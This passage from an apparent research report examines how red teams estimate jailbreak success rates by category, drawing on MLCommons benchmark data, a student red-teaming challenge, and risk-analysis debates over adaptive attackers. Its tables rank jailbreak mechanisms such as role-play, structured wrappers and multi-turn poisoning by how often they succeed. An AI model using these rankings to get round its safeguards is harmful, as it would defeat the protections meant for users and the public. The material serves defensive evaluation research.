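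Whether broad categories stay accurate for longer than narrow ones depends on what changes. Suppose a category has ten mechanisms, each with a success rate of 10% and an equal share of the attempts. If the developer fixes one of them completely, its old rate is 10 percentage points too high, while the category average falls only from 10% to 9%. If instead a new mechanism with a 40% success rate appears and accounts for half of all attempts, the ten old rates remain correct, but the category average rises from 10% to 25%.

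Broad averages are therefore more reliable than narrow rates when individual mechanisms change, but less reliable when attackers change how often they use each one. In the second case, a team with narrow rates can also recalculate the average if it knows the new proportions, which it can't do from a broad average alone.

Broad categories of attack stay usable because they are general enough to fit new attacks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still uses an older division of jailbreaks into two types. One exploits conflicts between a model's goals, such as being safe and following instructions, and the other uses kinds of input that safety training barely covered. But being able to classify new attacks this way doesn't show whether next year's attacks of either type will succeed as often as this year's.

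Old results would be more useful if new attacks mostly recombined known elements, because a team could then use results for the parts to predict results for a new combination. Giarrusso and colleagues, and Damianakis and Psounis, found that attackers commonly combine techniques, but this doesn't show that most new attacks are recombinations. Piet and colleagues warn that unseen jailbreaks often differ substantially from earlier ones. None of these studies compares how long rates for broad and narrow categories stay accurate. To test this, researchers could add mechanism labels to dated attacks, like those from 2023, and run them on one fixed model. They could then estimate both kinds of rate from the early months and check them against the later ones.

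A developer can watch for signs that old averages no longer apply. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a test that compares incoming attacks with known sources and signals when the mix has changed enough to justify recalibration. The test can be run without knowing whether the attacks succeeded. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because, with repeated checks, it will eventually raise a false alarm. Twenty independent weekly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one 64% of the time.

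### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about the same problem when they tried to estimate the risk of terrorist attacks. The US Department of Homeland Security and others used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence,

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the harm it then does. A category's attack success rate plays the part of vulnerability.

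Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence” for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*, objects that assigning probabilities to an intelligent opponent's actions can give ambiguous or mistaken results, and that the formula ignores correlations between its parts. For example, suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time at one site and 50% at another. If attackers make 50 attempts at each, 30 of the 100 will succeed. If they know which site is weaker and make 90 of their attempts there, 46 will succeed. Multiplying the 100 attempts by the sites' average vulnerability of 30% gives 30 in both cases.

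Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of probabilities. They assumed that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and saw no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered hazards. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to a risk assessment. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, the attacker may avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them and the bottom two because they look too hard. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might instead adopt whichever attack the experts put first, making their prediction correct whatever they chose.

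A published table of jailbreak success rates could have either effect, depending on who reads it and what they do next. Brown and Cox also show that averages can mislead even when the defender keeps them secret. They invented the following record of past attacks, of which the defender sees only the last row.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
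| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B succeeds more often than attack A for both skilled and less skilled attackers. A's overall success rate is four times B's only because skilled attackers have mostly used it. If the defender improves defenses against A and everyone switches to B, the overall success rate will rise from 29% to 49%, assuming each group's success rate with B stays the same.

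Red teams could easily produce a table like this, for instance if professionals work on one mechanism and volunteers on another. More data wouldn't help, because both overall rates are already based on more than 1,000 attempts. Partial pooling wouldn't help either, and dividing A and B into finer mechanisms might not, because the missing category is the type of attacker. The team needs to record who made each attempt, though even then the most important cell has only 11 observations.

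Ezell and a colleague answered that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show how the proposed alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) responded in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't account for what only the attacker knows, and that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They are right about the logic. Their examples refute the view that past rates are always a sound basis for defence, but don't show how often such rates are misleading in practice.

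The better practical evidence for this case comes from an evaluation of a system for forecasting political crises. Simple models that relied largely on the previous period's outcome came close to the target of 80% accuracy. A model that used only that outcome would miss every start and end of a conflict, because it would always predict no change. A category average can likewise look reliable through a long quiet period and then fail at the first change, when the developer most needs a warning.

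### When merging categories resists gaming

Developers, like attackers, respond to categories. A developer that has to meet a standard for each hazard has a reason to care where one category ends and another begins. Suppose a system fails the standard when more than 10% of the prompts for a hazard produce violations. It has three violations in 24 privacy prompts (12.5%) and none in 24 fraud prompts, so it fails on privacy. If the developer persuades the auditor that one of the three violating prompts was really about fraud, the rates become 8.7% for privacy and 4.0% for fraud, and the system passes on both.

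In *Sizing Up Categories*, a study of categories in law, Fennell (2021) considers two responses to this kind of manipulation. Regulators can split categories until crossing a line makes little difference, or lump them together so that there are fewer lines to cross. If the auditor merges privacy and fraud, there are three violations in 48 prompts, however each one is labeled. But the merged rate is 6.3%, so the system now passes without any argument about labels, and the weakness in privacy no longer shows.

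Fennell claims that lumping discourages gaming when belonging to a category has several opposing consequences, not that larger categories always work. Her main example is insurance. A policy that covers a single disease attracts people who know they are likely to get it, which drives up the price for everyone else. If the policy also covers a disease that the same people are unlikely to get, they have less to gain by joining and the others have less reason to leave.

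Privacy and fraud have no such relation, since a developer wants low rates for both. A closer parallel to the insurance case would judge violations together with refusals of harmless requests. A developer can reduce violations by making the system refuse more, but it will then refuse more harmless requests too. A combined standard would have penalized the model that became overcautious when Zhang and colleagues retrained it.

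Merging categories doesn't stop an attacker, who wants a usable answer and doesn't care what the auditor calls it. The attacker can exploit a weak mechanism just as easily when it sits inside a broad category. Fennell's argument therefore supports some kinds of broad category in rules and published scores, where someone has an interest in the label, but not in the records a team uses to find weaknesses.

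### How far averages survive

Most people who misuse an AI system are probably not expert attackers, and a defender of averages can start from there. Piet and colleagues believe that most real jailbreaks so far have been general-purpose prompts that people share and reuse. Automated attacks that search for a new prompt are rarer, they say, because they cost more and take expertise. If informed attackers make only a small share q of all attempts, the overall success rate in the first example is

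(1 − q) × 5.8% + q × 40%.

This comes to 7.5% if they make 5% of the attempts and 12.6% if they make 20%. An average that ignored them would be too low but still a reasonable starting point.

This reply works well for common, mild harms but poorly for rare, severe ones. Suppose informed attackers make 5% of the attempts and each of their successes does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary user's. They will then cause about 97% of the total harm, and the 5.8% is almost useless for estimating that harm.

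Sharing also weakens the case for treating unskilled users as random samplers, because it lets them learn which prompts to use. The website from which Piet and colleagues took many of their jailbreaks let users vote on what worked and listed the most popular prompts first. Someone with no skill could copy the top entry and get a success rate much nearer the maximum than the mean.

Attackers' ignorance gives the defender some protection, because attackers also draw conclusions from small samples. The attacker who stuck with the first mechanism that worked reached 28%, not 40%. Brown and Cox describe a case in which the simple forecast is right because the attacker can't learn enough to change plans. Attack A succeeds 30% of the time and attack B 60%. Further research might move the attacker's estimate for A to 25% or 35%, and for B to 40% or 80%. B remains the better choice for the attacker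 whatever the research shows, so the defender can safely prepare for B.

If the attacker can find out for certain which attacks will work, the forecast fails. Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both attacks fully, because the attacker will give up if neither would work, which lowers the chance of an attack from 100% to 72%. But every attack that takes place will then succeed, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, which is surely what the defender cares about. A developer who sees fewer attempts should likewise check whether the remaining ones succeed more often before concluding that the risk has fallen.

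Averages may also hold for short periods, which is long enough for many decisions. The slow drift in the 2023 data suggests that a rate measured one week was usually a fair guide to the next week's shared jailbreaks. This supports frequent testing with fresh prompts, but gives little support to a release decision that relies on one set of results for a year.

### Planning for the attacker's response

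Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization when the defender doesn't know what the attacker knows. The defender lists the attack probabilities that seem possible, which together form an uncertainty set, and chooses the action whose expected loss is smallest in the worst of these cases. In their example with attacks A and B, a successful attack on an undefended target costs a million lives. The defender can cut this to 100,000 for one of the two attacks, or to 200,000 for both. The table gives the expected loss in thousands of lives, depending on what the attacker can find out in advance. (If both attacks would work, the attacker picks A.)

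| Defence | Attacker learns nothing | Learns whether B will work | Learns whether each will work | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600 | 612 | 450 | 612 |
| All on B | 60 | 180 | 342 | 342 |
| Split between both | 120 | 144 | 144 | 144 |

A defender who relies on the original probabilities will put everything on B. Splitting the defence has by far the best worst case, but it doubles the expected loss if the attacker learns nothing. The result also depends on what the defender puts in the uncertainty set. If the set leaves out an important possibility, the plan offers no protection against it, and if it includes every imaginable attack, the defender may spend most of the budget on attacks that will never happen.

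Cox favours a game-theoretic method called two-level optimization. For each possible defence, the defender works out the attacker's best response, then chooses the defence that leaves the attacker worst off. Suppose 90% of past attempts used role-play and succeeded 10% of the time, while the other 10% used encoding and succeeded 30% of the time. The developer can repair one weakness and cut its success rate to 2%.

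| Repair | Success rate at the past mix | Success rate if attackers switch to the weakest mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 30% |
| Role-play | 4.8% | 30% |
| Encoding | 9.2% | 10% |

The average favours repairing role-play, while the two-level method favours repairing encoding. But to use the two-level method, the developer has to know attackers' options, goals and knowledge, and how hard it is for them to switch mechanisms. The developer also needs a success rate for every mechanism attackers might switch to, including the rate after each repair. Small samples estimate these fine-grained rates worst, and if the developer takes the mechanism with the highest observed rate as the attacker's best option, that reintroduces selection bias.

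Often the developer can choose what to repair without predicting the exact mix of later attempts. In this example, repairing role-play is the better choice only if more than 78% of later attempts still use it. The developer therefore just needs to predict whether encoding's share of all attempts will rise from 10% to more than 22% once role-play stops working.

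## How much failure rates differ between categories

The choice between broad categories, fine categories and partial pooling depends largely on the between-category variance. The worked examples so far have used invented values for it, but real values are available from published red-team results. The variance differs so much between dimensions that a team may be better off splitting its results along one dimension and merging them along another.

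### The MLCommons results by hazard

The fullest results come from the jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons released in October 2026. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems. They ranked models by recent downloads and took at most one per vendor in each of two size classes, giving three smaller systems (such as Qwen 2.5 7B) and five larger ones (such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The published results cover the 264 seed prompts and versions of them rewritten with eleven jailbreaks, each of which uses a single text prompt with no follow-up.

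Over all systems and hazards, the share of violating responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack.

| Hazard | Plain requests | Under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 |
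| Defamation | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Failure rates span almost 19 points across hazards for plain requests but only eight under attack. Maple and colleagues explain the difference by how often systems refuse the plain requests. Systems refuse a plainly worded request about violent crime nearly every time, but a jailbreak disguises the request, so failure rates have the most room to rise for the hazards that systems refuse most. A hazard's rate on plain requests is therefore a weak guide to its rate under attack. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.5, and sexual content has the highest rate on plain requests but only the seventh highest under attack.

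### The break-even on plain requests

The break-even sizes and typical errors below are arithmetic on the published rates, and MLCommons does not report them. Each rate for plain requests comes from 192 responses (24 prompts on eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three violations. The eleven rates have a standard deviation of 6.3 points. If the responses were independent, sampling noise alone would produce about 2.2 points, and subtracting one variance from the other leaves a between-category standard deviation of 5.8 points. The break-even sample size is then

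s²/t² = 0.0951/0.00341 ≈ 28 prompts per hazard.

MLCommons has 24 prompts per hazard for each system, which is close to the number at which splitting by hazard and merging hazards are equally accurate. For a single system with these eleven rates, the typical error would be 6.3 percentage points if each hazard's rate were estimated separately, 5.9 if one pooled rate were used for all hazards, and 4.5 with partial pooling, which shares data between hazards. On these figures, partial pooling is clearly better than splitting or merging.

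But the effect on individual hazards again differs from the average. With 24 prompts, partial pooling gives a hazard's own result a weight of 0.46. The estimate for violent crimes would therefore average 6.7%, more than four times the true rate, and its typical error would rise from 2.5 points to 5.4. For sexual content, at the other end of the table, the typical error would fall from 8.2 points to 6.6. Direct estimates are much noisier for high rates than for low ones, so hazards with high rates benefit more from pooling. A developer might accept an overestimate for violent crimes as a safe mistake, but it would also hide how well the system handles plain requests of this kind.

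The MLCommons assessment standard treats five hazards (hate, defamation, intellectual property, privacy and sexual content) as cases where the text itself is the harm, so a response can count as fully enabling without giving any instructions. Failure rates on plain requests average 16.3% for those five hazards and 6.8% for the other six. This division accounts for 63% of the observed variance between hazards. If a team used one rate for each group, its typical error with 24 prompts per hazard would be 4.1 percentage points, slightly lower than with partial pooling over all eleven. This somewhat overstates the benefit of grouping, because a good division is easier to notice once the rates are known, although this one comes from the scoring rules and not from the rates.

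### The same hazards under attack

Under attack, failure rates differ so little between hazards that there is little reason to estimate them separately. The eleven observed rates have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, and the true spread is probably smaller because some of that variation is noise. With a mean rate of 18.65%, separate estimates would need at least about 230 independent prompts per hazard to match the accuracy of a single pooled rate. With 24 such prompts per hazard, separate estimates would typically be off by 7.9 points and the pooled rate by 3.4.

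One system has at most 264 attacked responses per hazard, if every jailbreak was run on every seed. That is barely over the threshold, and all 264 come from the same 24 seed requests. There may be no real differences between hazards. If the attacked responses for a hazard, over all eight systems, carry only as much information as 230 independent ones, chance alone would be expected to produce the whole spread in the table.

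*Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result from experiments in which language models attacked one another. The domain of harm explained 0.2% of the variance in how harmful the outcome was, compared with 8.6% for the attacking model's family and 3.3% for the version of the attacker's instructions.

However, failure rates for different hazards don't always converge under attack. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), the success rate of one attack on GPT-5.4 ranged from 2% to 75% across six harm categories, although these rates come from only 20 distinct requests. The MLCommons table also averages over eleven jailbreaks and eight systems, so it could easily hide a pattern that appears with one jailbreak on one system.

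### Sorting the attacked responses by mechanism

The MLCommons results look very different when sorted by attack category. Role-play and templates succeeded 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which put a request inside a structured format, succeeded 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct override patterns and two categories that alter the wording of a request each succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

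| MLCommons results | Standard deviation between groups | Break-even per group |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests by hazard | 5.8 points | about 28 |
| Attacked requests by hazard | at most 2.5 points | at least about 230 |
| Attacked requests by attack category | about 11 points | about 13 |

The last row uses the six categories for which Maple and colleagues give figures in their text. It is approximate because they give only a range for four of the categories, but any values in that range would keep the break-even between 11 and 15.

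What a team groups failures by matters as well as how many groups it uses. The second and third rows describe responses from the same experiment, but splitting them by the eleven hazards is far less informative than splitting them by the six attack categories. A team that chose hazards because eleven headings looked more detailed than six would mostly be reporting noise.

Even six attack categories may be too many. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks succeed more often when they supply a legitimising frame or a structured container for the answer than when they only alter the surface of the request. Attacks in these two groups succeed about 34% and 13% of the time, and the split accounts for roughly 98% of the variance among the six categories. Within either group, a team would need more than 400 independent responses per category before separate estimates became more accurate than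 the group's overall rate.

The mechanism results may not extend to other attacks or settings. With eleven jailbreaks spread over seven reported categories, at least three categories contain only one jailbreak, so an apparent difference between mechanisms may reflect a difference between particular attacks. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show on two attack families and three open models that success rates also vary substantially with settings such as the template or the number of conversation rounds. They recommend that evaluators report how typical the best setting is and how much a single setting misses. MLCommons chose the settings that worked best on about 15 development prompts and three models, so its rates describe strong versions of each attack.

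The ranking may also change with the system. A system that can't decode an encoded request will give a harmless answer regardless of its safety training. A more capable system can read the request and may comply unless its safety training covers that encoding. Maple and colleagues think the inability to decode requests could explain the low failure rates for encoding. If so, those rates might rise as systems improve.

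### Shared seeds and different systems

The break-even of 28 treats the 192 responses for each hazard as independent, but eight systems answered the same 24 prompts. If a prompt that defeats one system tends to defeat others, the 192 responses are worth fewer than 192 independent ones. With a correlation of ρ between two systems' results on the same prompt, the effective number is

192/(1 + 7ρ).

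More of the observed spread is then noise and less of it reflects real differences between hazards.

| Correlation between systems on the same prompt | Effective responses per hazard | Standard deviation between hazards | Break-even per hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 192 | 5.8 points | 28 |
| 0.1 | 113 | 5.5 points | 31 |
| 0.3 | 62 | 4.9 points | 41 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 4.1 points | 58 |
| 1 | 24 | 0 | none |

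MLCommons does not publish this correlation, but evidence from elsewhere suggests that it isn't negligible. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) models jailbreak success with random effects for the prompt and for the participant who tried it, after allowing for the target model, the attack strategy and the harm scenario. On the log-odds scale, the variance was 3.67 between prompts and 0.43 between participants. If a typical prompt in some cell succeeds 10% of the time, a prompt one standard deviation more effective would succeed about 43% of the time, and one a standard deviation less effective about 1.6%. Differences this large remain after sorting by both strategy and scenario, so even a fine category can contain very different prompts.

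Differences between systems, by contrast, lower the break-even. The hazard table averages over eight systems, which may hide the strengths and weaknesses of any one of them. If a system's hazard rates depart from the common pattern by a standard deviation of 5 points, its own between-hazard standard deviation is about 7.7 points and its break-even falls to 16.

Maple and colleagues report that the systems responded very differently to attack. The violation rate rose by about 21 points on average in the three smaller systems and by 3.3 points in GPT-OSS 120B, but it fell in Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The researchers can't yet say whether the last three recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or gave answers that the judge misread.

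A table of hazard rates for each system would largely show how much failure rates differ between categories, but MLCommons withheld it. MLCommons had accepted a member organisation's proposal to publish results this sensitive only with margins of error, then found that it couldn't meet that condition. Its judge makes more errors than the target allows and returns only a yes or no, so a margin of error could account for sampling variation but not for the judge's uncertainty. Maple and colleagues also cite the small number of seeds. Sampling variation alone would be a serious obstacle on plain requests. A system with three violations in 24 has a 95% range of 4.3% to 31.0%, which contains nine of the eleven pooled hazard rates.

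MLCommons plans to publish results by system and category once it can attach such margins. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects to keep publishing only rates pooled over all systems. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for each system would help the organisations that respond to such abuse. So how much detail a public table gives can depend on who might misuse or need it, as well as on sample size.

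### Predicting one category from another

Two categories can have very different failure rates and still help predict each other, if the systems that do badly on one also do badly on the other. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested this on 79 models with 2,622 prompts in 12 categories, one of them harmless.

Helm and colleagues use a program to turn each model response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Models that give similar responses to the same prompts end up close together on a map. To predict a model's success rate for attacks in one category, the method places the model on a map made from its responses in another category and averages the known rates of its five nearest neighbours.

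The predictions had lower errors than guessing the average rate of all models, whichever category supplied the map. Prompts about adult content gave the best predictions, and the harmless prompts did about as well as the median harmful category. Helm and colleagues conclude that the map captures a model's general posture more than its weakness on a particular subject.

Predictions for other categories were least accurate when they were based on prompts about cybercrime and intrusion. For some source categories, the predictions did not consistently beat the much simpler rule of assigning each model the average rate of other models from the same provider. Categories with similar prompts tended to arrange the models in similar ways (a correlation of 0.65), so the choice of source category makes some difference.

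For a team with few observations, this supports sharing data between categories but not reporting one rate for all of them. A system that is generally easy to jailbreak may fail on fraud five times as often as on weapons, and so may every other system. To predict the failure rate in a category with few observations, the team could start from other systems' rate in that category and adjust it for how this system compares with them in other categories. The adjusted rate would usually be a better target for partial pooling than the system's own average across categories.

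Helm and colleagues also combined the map with a model's observed success rate on a small random set of prompts. On average, the combination was more accurate than the observed rate alone by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, 2.4 with ten and 0.3 with 50. The weight on the observed rate averaged 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50. Under the partial pooling formula, those weights correspond to a break-even of roughly five to ten prompts. This is much lower than any of the figures for hazards, because models differ so widely in their overall rates that a few prompts are enough to start telling them apart.

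Even a single model's failure rate can vary widely with its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before the user's messages. When Helm and colleagues gave Gemma-3-4b-it 100 different system prompts, its attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. A category average measured under one system prompt could be badly wrong under another, and dividing failures by hazard or mechanism would not correct it.

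The original data had 19 categories, which Helm and colleagues reduced to 12. They dropped two with fewer than 50 prompts and merged five small ones into others they considered close in meaning, including self-harm into hate speech. That may do little damage to a study of how models resemble one another, but a developer who needed a failure rate for self-harm could not recover it from the merged category.

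### Counts from the Rome challenge

In the student exercise in Rome, the counts shrink quickly as categories get finer. Giarrusso and colleagues count successes for each of their seven families, and a conversation can appear in several.

| Family | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
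| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |

These families differ much less than the MLCommons attack categories. After subtracting sampling noise, the standard deviation between them is about 1.4 percentage points, and the break-even is close to 600 conversations per family. If all seven had the same true rate and the counts were independent, differences at least this large would turn up about 24% of the time. Two headings outside the seven families differ more. Ready-made automatic attacks succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations (23.5%), and participants who used no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 (6.4%).

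Multiple labels probably reduce the measured differences between families, because a conversation that combines role-play with an encoded request counts equally towards both rates. Rates can differ more between the MLCommons categories, which are single-label.

In Rome, the participants' goals seem to have mattered more than their methods. One of the nine tasks, getting the model to break an arbitrary restriction, succeeded 48% of the time, against 13.6% overall. If the tasks had equal numbers of conversations, the standard deviation between them would be at least 13 points and the break-even would be about six conversations or fewer. In the MLCommons results under attack, failure rates differed by mechanism but not by harm. A team therefore has to estimate the between-category variance along each axis its labels allow, because the same axis won't always be the right one to split.

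Finer labels in Rome suggest larger differences, but the evidence is very limited. Participants used the three most common solo techniques alone only 51, 41 and 36 times. Incremental poisoning, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, succeeded in 12 of its 36 solo uses (33%, with a 95% range of 20% to 50%), about twice the rate for its family. Lexical techniques, which rely on short trigger phrases, succeeded in 12 of 41 solo uses.

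Those two techniques stand out partly because Giarrusso and colleagues picked them for having the most successes, so their true rates may well be lower. The best-performing pair of techniques, prefix injection with objective juxtaposition, succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, and the range for its true rate is 15% to 52%.

Larger collections can also have few requests in some categories. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses 7,826 harmful requests in 10 categories and 55 subcategories, with 28 to 599 requests per subcategory. Even the smallest subcategory would just reach the break-even if failure rates differed between subcategories as much as they do between the MLCommons hazards on plain requests. But if they differed as little as they do between those hazards under attack, the average subcategory, with 142 requests, would fall well short.

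### No direct test of coarse against fine

All these calculations estimate the best category size indirectly, from the spread of the failure rates. A direct test would estimate the rates from some of the red-team results, once with coarse categories and once with fine ones, and then check which estimates better predict the rest. No one appears to have published such a test on red-team data, although researchers have run similar tests in neighbouring fields.

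*Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) compares models of road-crash rates by how well they predict observations left out of the fitting. Partial pooling over seven classes of road beat complete pooling by 4,780 units of log predictive score, with a standard error of 225. The comparison omits separate estimates for each class because every class had plenty of data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. Its analysts fitted separate and partially pooled models to the results of five tasks and chose a partially pooled one using the same kind of test. Neither study compares all three options or involves an attacker.

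*CritICL* (2026) sorts the mistakes of small language models into types so that a larger model can retrieve relevant criticism, and an intermediate number of types worked best. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026) measures how far scores spread across categories of test question at three levels of detail. When the categories described a question's complexity, the spread grew with each finer level, from 0.007 to 0.053. Along two other dimensions, it peaked at the middle level. This fits the evidence that the useful level of detail depends on the dimension, but sampling noise also widens the spread, so some of the growth may not be real.

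A direct test on red-team data would have to sort the same prompts into both coarse and fine categories, because finer categories can change which prompts a team writes. If the team wrote separate prompts for each, it could not tell whether a difference in accuracy came from the grouping or from the prompts. In *NodeSyn* (2026), test questions generated from a taxonomy's third level produced failures on medical advice 29.8% of the time, compared with 24.9% for questions from the broader second level. For self-harm, the rate rose from 13.8% to 16.5%. Feffer and colleagues found the opposite in two of three domains of harm, where attacks succeeded less often when the instructions named the harm more narrowly.

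## What population red-team observations represent

A category's failure rate is an average over some set of inputs, so two teams can correctly report different rates for the same system and category if one uses more disguised requests than the other.

An estimate's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to approximate, including the inputs it averages over. Red-team prompts rarely come from the inputs a deployed system will receive. People write them to cause failures, benchmark builders select them based on how earlier systems responded, and automated attackers produce them by revising prompts that didn't work. Choosing broader or finer categories can make an estimate more precise, but it will still estimate an average over these prompts.

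### Stating what a rate measures

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often can't support the comparisons people draw from them. They ask evaluators to specify three things before testing: what counts as a success, which distribution of harmful requests the result should describe, and the conditions under which the attacker works. With one try per request, the estimand is

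α = the probability that s(L(P); P) = 1 when P is drawn from D,

where D is the distribution of requests, L(P) is the system's response to request P, and s is 1 if the response really is a violation. Two success rates are comparable if the two estimands are worth comparing and each rate measures its own estimand accurately.

The conditions can matter as much as the requests. In one published comparison, the reported success rate was 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one. For each request, the new attack could pick the most promising of 392 responses, while the older one had only one response. The two figures therefore estimate different things, and sampling more requests would only make each estimate more precise.

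Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar problem, because nobody calibrates how difficult the prompts are. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to setting a beginner's test on adult content and a graduate-level one on hate speech. The system may do worse on hate speech because that test is harder. They accept the comparison when each category's prompts reflect the harmful requests that users send to a deployed system. A higher rate then means that the system more often complies with that kind of request in ordinary use, but not that it is more vulnerable in some absolute sense.

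Chouldechova and colleagues use as their worked example the study by Chu and colleagues that sorted 17 attack methods into six categories. That study used 160 harmful requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation, and reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often for political activities, at over 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found one request where complying would clearly break the policy, two where it clearly would not, and seven that were borderline.

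Many of the requests are questions about whether the model can do something, rather than instructions to do it. One is whether it can generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could and asked for details, apparently treating this as a marketing campaign. A system that complied with all ten requests would have broken the policy between one and eight times, depending on how a reader judges the borderline cases. A success rate above 80% therefore can't be its rate of political violations.

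Finding this required reading the prompts, because no choice of category size would have exposed it. Merging political activities with other categories would have hidden the high figure, and partial pooling would have moved it towards the average, on the assumption that it was partly luck.

### How instructions change the sample

If a team's instructions include its categories, the categories can also affect which prompts it collects. Feffer and colleagues tested this by rewriting five real sets of red-teaming instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. Each version named one of three domains of harm at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the domain, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also emphasized instructions for making the poison ricin.

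This gave 45 sets of instructions. One language model wrote and refined 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers ran every attack on five target models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. They discarded faulty responses, and an AI judge scored the remaining 20,812.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broadest | Middle | Narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
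| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Only psychological harm follows the overall pattern, in which the middle level appears least productive. In the other two domains, attacks succeeded less often at each narrower level. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers refusals in well-guarded models. On GLM-5.2, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, and both narrower versions about 5%. For autonomy, the researchers think narrower instructions left the attacker with fewer useful ideas to try.

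The instructions also changed how much the domains differ, which determines whether a team should split or merge them. If the attacks are treated as independent, the break-even rule makes separate rates for the three domains worthwhile at about 150 attacks per domain under the broadest instructions and about 50 under the narrowest. Both numbers are rough because they come from only three domains. Still, a team could easily be wrong to measure the variance between categories in one exercise and apply it to another with different instructions.

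Each domain has only one example at each level of specificity, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of specificity from the effect of subject. Attacks about ricin may succeed less often than attacks about physical harm in general because models have stronger safeguards on that subject, and a different narrow example might have raised the rate. Attacks also succeeded more often when the original instructions included examples (21.7%) than when they didn't (14.4%), although the researchers did not assign this feature at random.

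Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms in a domain reflects the instructions as well as the model. That seems right, so differences in rates between exercises with different instructions shouldn't be attributed to the systems alone. But their experiment can't show whether coarse or fine categories predict better, because they didn't use one set of results to predict another. Narrower instructions might produce fewer successes and still give a more accurate forecast for the harm they name.

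### A bias that more data does not remove

In a probability sample, every unit has a known, nonzero chance of being drawn. Kawano and colleagues built their methods of sharing data between categories on such samples. They used PRISM, a collection of chatbot responses rated by users, to show what happens when the data don't come from a probability sample.

Kawano and colleagues skewed their samples by making each response that participants chose only 0.54 times as likely to be included as one they rejected. They then estimated average satisfaction as if the samples were random. Because participants had rated the chosen responses much higher, the estimates were too low, and they stayed too low as the samples grew. The 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

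The selection was mild, with a correlation of only about 0.03 in magnitude between a response's rating and its inclusion when 5% of the responses were sampled. That produces about as much bias as a typical opt-in online survey. Correcting the estimates with an AI judge's predictions doesn't remove the bias, because the responses used to check the judge come from the same skewed sample.

An invented red-team case shows why a larger sample can be more misleading. Suppose 10% of the responses in a category are violations, and a violation is twice as likely as a safe response to reach a reviewer, perhaps because users complain. The reviewers will see a violation rate of

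(2 × 10%)/(2 × 10% + 90%) = 18.2%.

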